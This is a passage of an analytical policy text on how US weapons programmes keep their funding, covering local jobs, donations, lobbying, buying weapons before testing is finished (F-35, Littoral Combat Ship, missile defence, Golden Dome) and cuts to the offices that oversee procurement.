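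An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 100 legislators have work on a weapon in their districts and another 100 don't. Some are hawks, who generally favour military spending, and the rest are sceptics. Ninety per cent of hawks vote for the weapon, whether or not their districts have work on it. Among sceptics, 30 per cent of those with work in their districts vote for it, and 20 per cent of those without.

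| | Hawks voting yes | Sceptics voting yes | Total voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 districts with work | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |
| 100 districts without work | 27 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 41 |

The jobs changed only two votes, because four of the twenty sceptics in the first group would have voted yes anyway. A researcher who compared only the totals would find a gap of 37 votes and might attribute all of it to jobs. Comparing hawks with hawks and sceptics with sceptics removes most of this error. Two votes can still matter, as they would have when the Senate split 50 to 50 over Safeguard.

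Most studies that control for ideology find that it affects legislators' votes on weapons far more than local defence work does. Richard Fleisher found this for Senate votes on the B-1 in *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senate Voting on the B-1 Bomber* (1985). James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion about votes on nuclear weapons programmes in *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990). Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) found little sign that the Pentagon steered contracts to particular districts to win votes.

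Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) gives local jobs more weight. She looked at how heavily a district's economy relied on defence, since a factory matters more in a place with few other employers. Legislators from the most dependent districts, many of them rural or semi-rural, were more likely to support high military spending. These studies measure local benefits too differently for their results to be combined into one effect size.

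Other researchers have studied whether committee seats bring contracts. Barry Rundquist and Thomas Carsey tracked military contracts across the states over several decades in *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002). They found that states with more defence work gained more seats on the defence committees, and that those seats then brought in more work. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler used a stricter test in *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016). They compared federal spending in the same district before and after its legislator changed committees, which removes any fixed difference between districts. An ordinary committee seat made little difference, but chairing an appropriations subcommittee brought in more money. Their data covered federal spending in general, so the effect for weapons alone could be larger or smaller.

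The voting studies may understate the influence of jobs. Researchers usually measure ideology by how legislators have voted, and some of those votes were about defence. If a factory in her district gradually led a legislator to support defence spending, researchers would attribute her votes to ideology rather than jobs. Records of prime contracts also miss much of the subcontracted work. And if a builder put suppliers in every district, researchers would have no districts without work to compare them with, so they would find no effect even if the political engineering had completely succeeded.

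On this evidence, local work probably sways some otherwise undecided legislators, especially where the local economy depends on it, but it doesn't explain why most legislators vote as they do. Floor votes are also only part of how weapons stay funded, because a few committee members can often protect a weapon before anyone else votes.

### Global Hawk Block 30

The Air Force worked with its contractor on the B-1, but it opposed Northrop Grumman over the Global Hawk Block 30, a large unmanned aircraft the company built to watch wide areas for more than a day at a time. The cost of a Global Hawk rose from about $88 million in 2001 to $223 million in 2012, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. In May 2011 the test office found that when crews flew the Block 30 almost continuously, it provided less than half the required coverage of its targets.

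The Air Force decided to stop buying the Block 30, store the ones it had and rely on the older, piloted U-2. It expected this to save $2.5 billion over five years. Northrop Grumman responded with a website and a flyer listing 303 suppliers in 36 states, to which it paid almost $600 million. The average was about $2 million per supplier, a small sum for a congressional district of about 700,000 people. The company's final assembly plant probably mattered more, because it was in the California district of Howard McKeon, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee.

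McKeon's committee told the Air Force to keep flying the Block 30. The Senate committee accepted the Air Force's case but conceded in negotiations with the House over the final bill. Congress's defence laws for 2013 required the Air Force to operate the aircraft through 2014, at about $260 million a year, and to spend up to $443 million on three more. The White House and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed this.

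Roscoe Bartlett, whose subcommittee drafted the order, later said that his colleagues "see the military as a jobs program". But he also said the Air Force had never convinced him that retiring the drones would save money. The service had damaged its own credibility by reversing its position. Early in 2011 it asked to retire all 33 U-2s and replace them with the Block 30, and that same year the Department told Congress that the Global Hawk programme was essential to national security. Within months the Air Force wanted to retire the Block 30s and keep the U-2s.

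The Department reversed its position again in February 2014, when Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, proposed keeping the Global Hawk and retiring the U-2 because the drone had become cheaper to operate. He called it a close decision. The contractor's argument about operating costs therefore had some merit, but it didn't address what the testers had found in 2011.

The service hadn't led the campaign for the weapon, and its opposition wasn't enough to stop the weapon. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the same committees also refused when the Army wanted to save $3 billion by pausing refurbishment of the M1 tank.

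### What campaign contributions buy

Northrop Grumman's donations during the dispute illustrate why timing is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. The company's political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects money for election campaigns, gave McKeon's campaign organisations $10,000 in February and March 2012, while his committee was holding hearings on the aircraft. In the week after Bartlett's subcommittee voted to keep it flying, the company gave $26,500 to seven of the subcommittee's members. The later donations could have bought the vote only if the members were expecting them. The company said its PAC gives only when legislators ask.

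McKeon received at least $113,000 from the company's PAC and employees between January 2009 and mid-2013, as he rose to lead the committee, up from $28,950 in the previous four years. Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer found more broadly in *Money in Exile* (2016) that business donors cut their contributions to legislators who were forced off committees because their party had lost an election. Donors evidently respond to a legislator's committee position, which helps explain why contributions and favorable votes are correlated.

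Direct evidence that campaign contributions change legislators' votes is weak. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. They also noted that defence firms and their employees gave less than $25 million in the 2000 election cycle, while the government spent about $134 billion on military procurement. If donations reliably bought votes, the firms would surely give far more.

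Donations seem to buy access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports an experiment with 191 congressional offices. A political group asked each office for a meeting and told a random selection of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told this. The experiment didn't involve weapons, and getting a meeting is not the same as winning a vote, but a meeting is useful to a contractor with a complicated case to make.

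A donation may matter more for a small item that nobody else is watching. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, describes a $2.6 million contract that Representative Silvestre Reyes had added to a defence bill for Digital Fusion, an engineering firm with a branch in his district. The firm did not have to compete for it. Five weeks after Congress approved the bill, the firm gave Reyes's campaign $24,000. Both denied any connection, and Davis says Reyes broke no laws.

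Davis, a Marine Corps major, concludes that legislators usually put local jobs ahead of what the armed forces need. But he assumes that the Department's requests are sound, which the B-1 gives some reason to doubt.

### What lobbyists add

Lobbyists do most of their work before a vote, when they supply arguments, figures and sometimes the wording of a bill. Northrop Grumman circulated an analysis of Air Force data that made the Global Hawk look cheaper to operate than the U-2. Representative Jim Moran, who had helped persuade the company to move its headquarters to his district, made the same claim while challenging Air Force leaders at a hearing. Bartlett said his staff director had met the company's lobbyists and then cleared the wording of the order with McKeon's staff.

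In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff call this kind of help a subsidy. They argue that lobbyists mostly give free labour to legislators who already agree with them, so they can affect the result without changing anyone's mind.

Lobbying can also fail. *Defense Line Item*, a case study that does not name the company or its product, describes a contractor whose equipment the Navy decided in 1998 to remove from some ageing ships. The company feared that foreign navies would take the removal as a bad sign. It argued that Navy policy required the parts of a weapons system to stay together, and that the equipment helped catch drug smugglers. The company won in the House but lost in the Senate, which left the Navy free to remove the equipment.

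### Hiring former officials

A contractor that hires a former general or congressional aide gets both expertise and contacts, and it is hard to tell which the contractor is paying for. Northrop Grumman's 26 lobbyists on Global Hawk and surveillance issues included three former aides to the House Appropriations Committee.

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) reported that in 2019, 14 major contractors employed 1,718 former Defense Department officials who had left the department in recent years after holding senior or procurement posts. William Hartung and Dillon Fisher of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, found in *March of the Four-Stars* (2023) that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who had retired since June 2018 had gone to work for the arms industry in some role.

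These figures count the people who had the opportunity to use their contacts, but don't show what they did with it. An earlier GAO review, from 2008, gave slightly more direct evidence. It estimated that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts that their old offices managed, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen themselves.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their expertise. They studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by an average of 24 per cent. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying for the connection. The study covered lobbyists in all industries, and it measured what clients would pay, which may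 be more than the connection was worth.

In a few cases the effect on a weapons purchase is on record. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job with Boeing in 2002 while she was handling a deal to lease its tanker aircraft. She later admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than she thought right, and she went to prison. She was caught because she had broken the law, but it is legal for an official to hope for a contractor's job and so never write down a doubt about its product, and this leaves no record of an objection.

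## Buying and fielding before testing is finished

Even a recorded objection can come too late to stop a purchase. Under concurrency, production runs alongside development and testing, so the factory may have delivered hundreds of weapons before anyone reads the test report.

A concurrent programme buys factory tools and slow-to-make parts while it is still developing a weapon, and orders the first batches before the tests end. A cautious programme finishes testing before it sets up a production line. After placing the early orders, the service often sets up bases, simulators and training schools too. If the design is sound, the service gets its weapon years earlier, and the factory doesn't lose skilled workers, as it would if it had to wait for test results. A little concurrency is hard to avoid, because testers need some production models.

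If the design has a fault, every unit built before someone finds it has the same fault. The service can repair each unit, which usually costs far more than correcting the design before production would have, or leave the units unrepaired and use them for less demanding tasks.

Suppose a factory builds 40 aircraft a year and starts three years before testing ends. Starting early saves the service $300 million a year on keeping old aircraft flying, or $900 million over the three years. Testers then find a fault that costs $15 million per aircraft to repair, or $1.8 billion for the 120 already built. On these invented figures, starting early saves money on average only if the chance of such a fault is below 50 per cent, and new designs usually have several faults.

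Early purchases also mean that more people would lose if the programme stopped. By the end of the third year, squadrons have trained on the 120 aircraft, the service may have retired the older ones, and allies may have placed orders. Suppliers also employ workers to build the aircraft, and those workers are easier to organise than people who might be hired later.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers want to show that a weapon works at least 90 per cent of the time. If its true success rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 22 trials that chance is just under 10 per cent. A weapon with a lower success rate would be even less likely to get through, so 22 successes without a failure give the testers 90 per cent confidence in their claim. In general, showing a success rate of at least *p* with confidence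 *C* takes

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(p)

trials without a failure, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Success rate to show | Confidence | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 11 |
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that no result affects another. The design has to stay the same throughout, and the testers have to fix the number of trials in advance and count every one. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is usually the hardest condition to meet. If one trial fails, the number required rises from 22 to 38. Five successes in five trials show, with 90 per cent confidence, only that the weapon works at least 63 per cent of the time.

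### The F-35

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter, in three versions for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy, and sells it to allies. The Defense Department ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, within a year of the first test flight. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Department's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".

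The faults emerged during production. In 2010 a main bulkhead of the Marine Corps version cracked in a ground test. In early trials of the Navy version, the hook that stops the aircraft on a carrier missed the cable on all eight attempts. GAO reported in 2013 that repairing aircraft from the first ten production batches would cost an estimated $1.7 billion. Some early aircraft may never match later ones. The test office warned in its report for 2018 that the oldest Marine Corps aircraft might last only 2,100 flying hours, against the 8,000 the Marines had expected. In 2017 the services also considered leaving 108 early jets without the full combat software because of the cost of upgrading them.

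The programme redesigned the faulty parts, and the Department postponed buying 410 aircraft so that fewer would need repairs. The programme's defenders also pointed out that keeping the factory busy lowers prices. By 2019 the price of the Air Force version had fallen below $80 million per aircraft. This is a fair answer on cost, since $1.7 billion was less than half of one per cent of what the Department expected to spend on developing and buying the F-35.

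Early purchases of the F-35 took away most of the testers' influence. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015, and the Air Force followed in 2016. Formal operational testing began only in December 2018 and ended in September 2023. When the Defense Department approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered about a thousand aircraft. The test office had found year after year that the fleet was less reliable and harder to maintain than the services required, but by 2024 nobody could realistically have used that finding to stop the programme.

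The programme then repeated much of this with Block 4, a package of new weapons, sensors and software. Its estimated cost had grown from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise*. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Block 4 was at least five years late and would do less than originally planned. Block 4 depends on a set of new computers called TR-3, which Lockheed Martin was building into aircraft before their software was ready. The Department refused to accept deliveries for a year, then took the jets with unfinished software. Aircraft built between mid-2023 and the end of 2025 would have limited combat capability at best and would probably serve as trainers, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025).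 The TR-3 contract was worth $712 million in 2018, and the Department has since absorbed $1.14 billion in extra costs, The Edge Singapore reports.

Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, kept receiving bonuses meant to encourage on-time delivery. GAO found that deliveries in 2024 averaged 238 days late, and that the Department had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives over several years while the delays grew. The Department partly disagreed with two of GAO's six recommendations, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*.

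The share of time that an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Buying aircraft before testing was finished explains only part of this fall. Air Force officials attributed it to corrosion as well as to software delays affecting new aircraft, according to TechRadar's *800 F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify its $1.6 trillion price tag*. Senate appropriators still proposed an extra $4.1 billion in November 2026 to buy 25 F-35s on top of the 32 in the regular budget request, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*. The total of 57 would be fewer than the 85 the administration wanted, 53 of which it had hoped to buy through a separate reconciliation law.

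### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy had a better argument than most for buying the Littoral Combat Ship early. It wanted a small, fast ship for coastal waters that could switch between hunting mines, hunting submarines and fighting small boats by changing its equipment. Because the equipment came in separate packages, the Navy could build the ships first and add each package when it was ready, and a fault in one package wouldn't mean rebuilding the ship.

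The Navy originally hoped to pay about $220 million for each Littoral Combat Ship, excluding the mission packages, the interchangeable equipment the ship would carry for different missions. The first two ships cost more than $600 million each. The Navy had planned to choose between two rival designs, one built in Wisconsin and the other in Alabama, but in December 2010 it ordered both, with contracts for up to ten ships of each. At the time, it had only two ships in service and hadn't finished testing any of the packages. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office suggested that Congress consider limiting the program's funding until the Navy had finished studying what the ships could do.

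Michael Gilmore, who ran the test office, told a Senate committee in December 2016 that neither design was likely to survive heavy combat. He also said the ships had a near-zero chance of completing a thirty-day mission without a critical failure in a system needed in wartime. By then the Navy had ordered more than two dozen. It replied that it had deliberately traded protection for speed and a lower price, and that in a major war the ships would work alongside larger ones. That answers the concern about survival if commanders keep the ships out of danger, but it doesn't address the breakdowns.

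The packages failed as well. The Navy cancelled the mine-hunting package's main underwater vehicle in 2016 because it kept breaking down, and gave up on the submarine-hunting package in 2022. Replacement mine-hunting equipment was not ready until 2023, fifteen years after the first ship entered service. Separating the ship from its equipment had made the purchase look safer than it was, because the ship could do little without a working package.

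Some of the objections had an effect. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, told the Navy to sign no contracts beyond 32 littoral combat ships, partly over doubts that they could survive against a capable enemy. For 2019 the Navy asked for one ship and Congress funded three, and the Navy ended up with 35 in total.

In 2022 the Navy reversed its position and asked to retire nine of the Wisconsin-built ships. The newest had served less than two years of an expected twenty-five. Admiral Michael Gilday, the head of the Navy, told Congress that he didn't want to spend more on a system that couldn't track a modern submarine. The Navy expected to save about $4.3 billion over five years. Eric Lipton of the *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that a trade association led a campaign against the plan shortly after its members had won contracts worth up to $3 billion to repair and supply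 the ships. Local legislators in Florida, where most of the nine were based, also objected. Congress let the Navy retire four and barred it from retiring the other five.

Repair firms had no stake in this ship before the Navy bought it. They made money by keeping the ships running, and a ship that often broke down gave them more work than a reliable one. Still, legislators had an argument on the merits, because the fleet was short of ships and the Navy had no replacements ready. In September 2024 the USS *Indianapolis*, one of the five ships legislators had saved, survived a Houthi missile and drone attack near the Red Sea while sailing with two destroyers. The Navy had said it would use the ships in roughly this way in dangerous areas.

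### Missile defence since 2002

In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty that had limited missile defences since the time of Safeguard. He wanted, by 2004, a system that could stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The result was the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which now has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into a warhead in space and destroys it by the force of the collision.

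To meet the deadline, the Bush administration exempted the missile defence system from the Defense Department's usual "fly before you buy" rules, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers. The Missile Defense Agency used designs that often existed only as prototypes, and it put most of the interceptors in their silos before their design had ever hit a target. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, argued that some defence was better than none and that the country would learn by installing a system and improving it. He openly accepted the risk of fielding the system before testing was finished, so the technical objection was outweighed at that stage rather than overridden.

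Improving the system was slow and expensive. One type of kill vehicle failed two flight tests in 2010, after the Agency had already installed some. GAO reported in 2014 that the cost of proving and fixing it had grown from $236 million to almost $2 billion. The American Physical Society counts seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle in fifteen years. The last ended in 2019, after its cost had tripled. Each interceptor of the next type will cost more than half a billion dollars, and the Society expects the whole system to cost about $90 billion.

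The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, or 55 per cent. The tests involved more than one kind of kill vehicle, but even if they had been identical, the results would establish with 90 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is above about 38 per cent. The tests were also easier than a real attack. Only two targets had the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the sun lit the target against a dark background, and any decoys looked much brighter or dimmer than the warhead.

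More testing would help, but each test costs $200 million to $300 million. Twenty-two successful tests in a row would cost at least $4.4 billion and, at the pace so far, take more than 25 years. Running 299 tests would cost $60 billion to $90 billion, and the high end of that range is as much as the entire system costs. The Agency therefore has to rely heavily on computer models. In 2021 the test office found these models insufficient to measure the system's effectiveness.

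Commanders would make up for the low success rate by firing four or five interceptors at each target. If each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting and the failures are independent, the chance that four all miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, so they would destroy the warhead about 96 per cent of the time. President Donald Trump's 2017 claim that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97 per cent of the time probably came from a calculation like this.

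The failures may well not be independent. Suppose instead that an interceptor misses only when a decoy fools it, which happens 45 per cent of the time, and that a decoy that fools one interceptor fools all four. Then the chance of success is 55 per cent whether commanders fire one interceptor or four. Against a decoy that always works, the chance is zero however many they fire.

| Cause of failure | Chance that four interceptors stop one warhead |
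|---|---|
| Independent faults only | 96% |
| A shared cause 25% of the time, otherwise independent faults | 75% |
| A shared cause only | 55% |

In the middle row, extra shots can never raise the chance above 75 per cent. Decoys also use up interceptors. At four interceptors per object, 44 can engage only 11 objects, and six missiles with one convincing decoy each would present 12.

The Missile Defense Agency disputed the conclusions of an earlier edition of the physicists' study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Despite the hit rate, the test office concluded in 2024 that the system, with all its sensors, had shown it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may have some ability against such an attack. The remaining dispute is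 over whether North Korea has good decoys, or soon will. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can settle that, but the physics is old and well known. American intelligence predicted in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have developed simple decoys by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles, and North Korea has been flight-testing such missiles since 2017.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a far larger system, Golden Dome, to protect the whole country against every kind of missile from any enemy. It would connect existing radars and interceptors with new interceptors in orbit. Trump priced it at $175 billion, according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), and wanted it finished by the end of his term. In March 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, raised the estimate to $185 billion and said the system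 would be finished in 2035, seven years later than first planned, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes cost estimates for Congress, put the cost of a national missile defense system at $1.2 trillion over twenty years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gives a range that starts at $250 billion, but accounts of its upper end differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* puts it at $2.4 trillion, while Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, quotes $3.6 trillion from the same institute.

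Guetlein calls the outside estimates false because "they're not estimating what we're building", as quoted in Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026). He has a point. David Mosher, who leads CBO's national security work, told senators in September that CBO had priced a system to match Trump's order and hadn't estimated the Department's system. A smaller system could cost less. But Guetlein's office had turned down CBO's requests for briefings, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Declined To Brief CBO On Golden Dome*. It briefed CBO four months after the estimate came out, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). The public still can't compare the two figures, because the Department's design is largely secret.

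Most of the gap comes from the interceptors in orbit, which account for about 70 per cent of CBO's estimate of equipment costs. Without them, the system CBO modelled would still cost roughly $300 billion to develop and buy. In April Guetlein told Congress that space-based interceptors might be too expensive to include in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Dropping them would make the $185 billion figure more plausible, but Golden Dome would then fall well short of the system Trump ordered.

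These interceptors cost so much because the system needs so many of them. Each would try to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before the missile can release decoys. Current missiles burn for three to five minutes, and a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time too far away to reach one in that time. The American Physical Society calculates that stopping one liquid-fuel North Korean missile would take at least 400 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten launched together would take about 4,000. Solid-fuel missiles burn out faster, so the numbers rise to 1,600 and about 16,000. CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors and could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*.

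Golden Dome's first stage has a narrower purpose than Trump's order set out, as happened with Safeguard. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, it is due by 2028, will mostly use equipment the military already owns, and is intended to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a strike meant to kill the country's leaders. This goal is more realistic, but even a small attack could be hard to stop. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that North Korea may soon be able to launch twenty missiles with several warheads each, along with sophisticated decoys. Guetlein has hinted at two major successful tests. Even if the tests were realistic, two successes out of two would show with 90 per cent confidence only that the success rate is at least about 32 per cent.

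Even so, the government is committing money quickly. By August 2026 it had obligated 90 per cent of an initial $22.5 billion, and Guetlein said that radars, interceptors and sites were all on contract. Later that month he warned an audience made up largely of contractors that the programme would stop without new money. He asked any who talked to their representatives to "please let them know your thoughts", according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026). Members of Congress have formed a Golden Dome Caucus. One of its founders, Jeff Crank, represents Colorado Springs, and the project could be a windfall for his state's large aerospace industry, according to Colorado Politics' *General charged with Golden Dome raises alarm over future funding* (2026).

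The administration asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a reconciliation bill and only $400 million in the regular budget. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion in the regular budget, about $8.1 billion less than the administration's total request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress had not settled the funding by mid-November, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

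Parts of Golden Dome are better protected against concurrency than the 2004 system was. Twelve companies won contracts to build prototype space interceptors, with $3.2 billion set aside for the work. The Department has since dropped several companies, including SpaceX, from parts of the contest for poor results in early trials, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, a Russian-language report based on Bloomberg's. Testing prototypes against each other before choosing one is close to what critics of concurrency recommend. It will help only if the Department waits for the results, but the 2028 deadline has more to do with Trump's term in office than with the engineering.

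### When fielding early makes sense

Waiting for tests to finish during a war carries risks that test reports leave out. Soldiers may die because they lack a weapon that would have helped them even if it worked only half the time, and an enemy who has just introduced something new won't wait for a full set of trials. Early users also find problems that testers would miss.

The Air Force used the Joint STARS radar aircraft in combat before it had finished testing it. The aircraft, a converted airliner, could track moving vehicles on the ground from far away. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Air Force had two test aircraft and didn't expect the system to be ready for years. It sent both to the Gulf with contractor engineers on board. The planes flew 49 combat missions in early 1991 and gave commanders a view of Iraqi columns that nothing else could provide.

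The Air Force fielded Joint STARS before testing was finished, but did not buy it that early. If the radar had failed, the Air Force would have lost the use of two test aircraft for a few weeks, and commanders would have returned to their other sources. The crews could also see every night whether the radar was working. Homeland missile defence has none of these advantages. Its first real use would be against a nuclear attack, when a miss could mean the loss of a city and there would be no time to correct the fault.

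Use in combat isn't always a reliable test either. In the same war the Army rushed a new version of its Patriot missile to the Gulf to shoot down Iraqi Scuds. President George H. W. Bush said in February 1991 that it had stopped 41 of 42. GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. Ten days after Bush spoke, a timing error in one battery's software let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks, a day before the corrected software reached the battery.

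The Defense Department approved full-rate production of the Air Force's Joint STARS aircraft in 1996. GAO called the decision premature and risky because the aircraft's operational test results didn't support it.

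## Weakening the offices and people who object

GAO could call the Joint STARS decision premature because testers had tried the aircraft in realistic conditions and recorded the results. A weapon's sponsors have fewer objections to answer when nobody does this testing or nobody with authority reads the results.

An objection can lose its force in four ways before anyone debates its merits. A government can abolish or shrink the office that would have raised it, or restrict the data that office can see. A service can choose a purchasing process with fewer checks. A warning can also fail to reach the person who makes the decision. None of this requires bad faith, since offices do take on unnecessary work and some secrets are worth keeping.

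### Nixon's science advisers

President Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Most of its members were university scientists who served part time, so their careers didn't depend on the Defense Department.

In January 1973 Nixon accepted the committee members' resignations and appointed no replacements. He also sent Congress a plan to close the White House office that supported the committee and give its work to the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds university research. He told Congress that he wanted a smaller White House staff and that the Foundation could now do the job. For advice on military technology, he would rely mainly on the Defense Department, which also wanted to buy the weapons it would be advising him about.

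Nixon also had grievances against the scientists, some of whom had opposed Safeguard in public. Richard Garwin, a committee member, had led a White House review of a planned supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. He then testified against the aircraft in Congress, which stopped funding it in 1971. Zuoyue Wang's history of the committee, *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), describes how its members lost the President's trust through such disputes. Nixon had a point, because a president who expects his advisers to campaign against him will stop asking for their advice. Garwin answered that he had testified as a private citizen, using public information.

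Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, but no outside committee reported directly to the President again until 1990. President Reagan's science adviser learned of his plan for a shield against Soviet missiles only days before Reagan proposed it in a speech in March 1983. A committee might not have changed Reagan's mind, since President Johnson had one in 1967 and still approved the Sentinel missile defense system.

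### The attempt to abolish CAPE

In December 2022 Congress required the Navy by law to have 31 amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their landing craft. The Defense Department's next budget left further ships out of its five-year plan, and the Marine Corps asked for one on its unfunded priorities list. In June 2023 Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed a draft defence bill that would have abolished CAPE, which estimates what weapons will cost and compares them with their alternatives. According to a senior aide in Congress, annoyance about the ships lay behind the proposal (Bertuca, 2023, *House Armed Services Committee proposes axing CAPE over amphib debate*). The draft let the Secretary of Defense decide who would take over some of the office's work (Defense Daily, *HASC Threatens To Shutter CAPE Over Amphibious Ship Reviews*).

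In Defense One's *Republicans Want to Ax Pentagon Budget Office*, a Republican aide said that CAPE slowed purchases, added requirements to programmes Congress had already approved, and was reopening a number that Congress had settled by law. A senior defence official replied that the law had come when the budget was nearly finished. The Navy bought these ships every other year and had just ordered one, so the official thought there was time to look for the cheapest way to carry the Marines.

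The Republicans had a strong case about the number, because the Constitution lets Congress decide how large a navy to pay for. But CAPE only advises, so abolishing it would have left the Secretary with the same power and less analysis. The official also said that when the Marine Corps planned to buy new Reaper drones, CAPE found that the Air Force had spare ones in crates, which saved more than $100 million.

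The final act, which President Biden signed that December, kept CAPE but required it to set up a small team to challenge its own analyses. The ships' supporters got most of what they wanted, and in September 2024 the Navy signed contracts for four more. CAPE had about 160 staff at the time of the dispute, and a GAO review of staff cuts since January 2025 still lists it among the Department's offices. But because the services make most Milestone B decisions, CAPE's influence depends heavily on whether the Secretary wants its advice. No public evidence shows whether the threat made its analysts more cautious.

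### How far Hegseth cut the test office

Hegseth went further with the test office, without needing a new law. On 27 May 2025 he ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support, giving the contractors seven days. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and that the change would get weapons to troops faster and save $300 million a year.

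Reports of the cut's size range from half to three quarters because they count different people. The Washington Times (2025) counted 94 employees, 12 of them in uniform. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported 118 civilians. GAO later counted 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

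| What the figure counts | Before | After the order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military employees | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Civilian employees | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Authorised civilian positions, filled or vacant | 126 | 30 | 76% |

These definitions don't explain why the Washington Times' total implies 82 civilians rather than 106 or 118. The sources may have counted on different dates, since federal staff were leaving throughout that spring. The positions in an appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total only 89 for May 2025, probably because it leaves out the divisions that the reorganisation closed. Like the other sources, the appendix lists 30 positions remaining in June, and it shows a recovery to 45 by January 2026.

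These counts exclude the contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which designed tests and analysed results for the office.

The claimed saving was most of the office's budget of about $377 million, but only 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the administration requested for defence in 2027. GAO estimated that repairing the early F-35s would cost $1.7 billion, more than five years of the saving. This comparison slightly overstates the office's value, because a test report saves money only if someone acts on it, and the Department went on buying F-35s.

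### Whether the cuts will do harm

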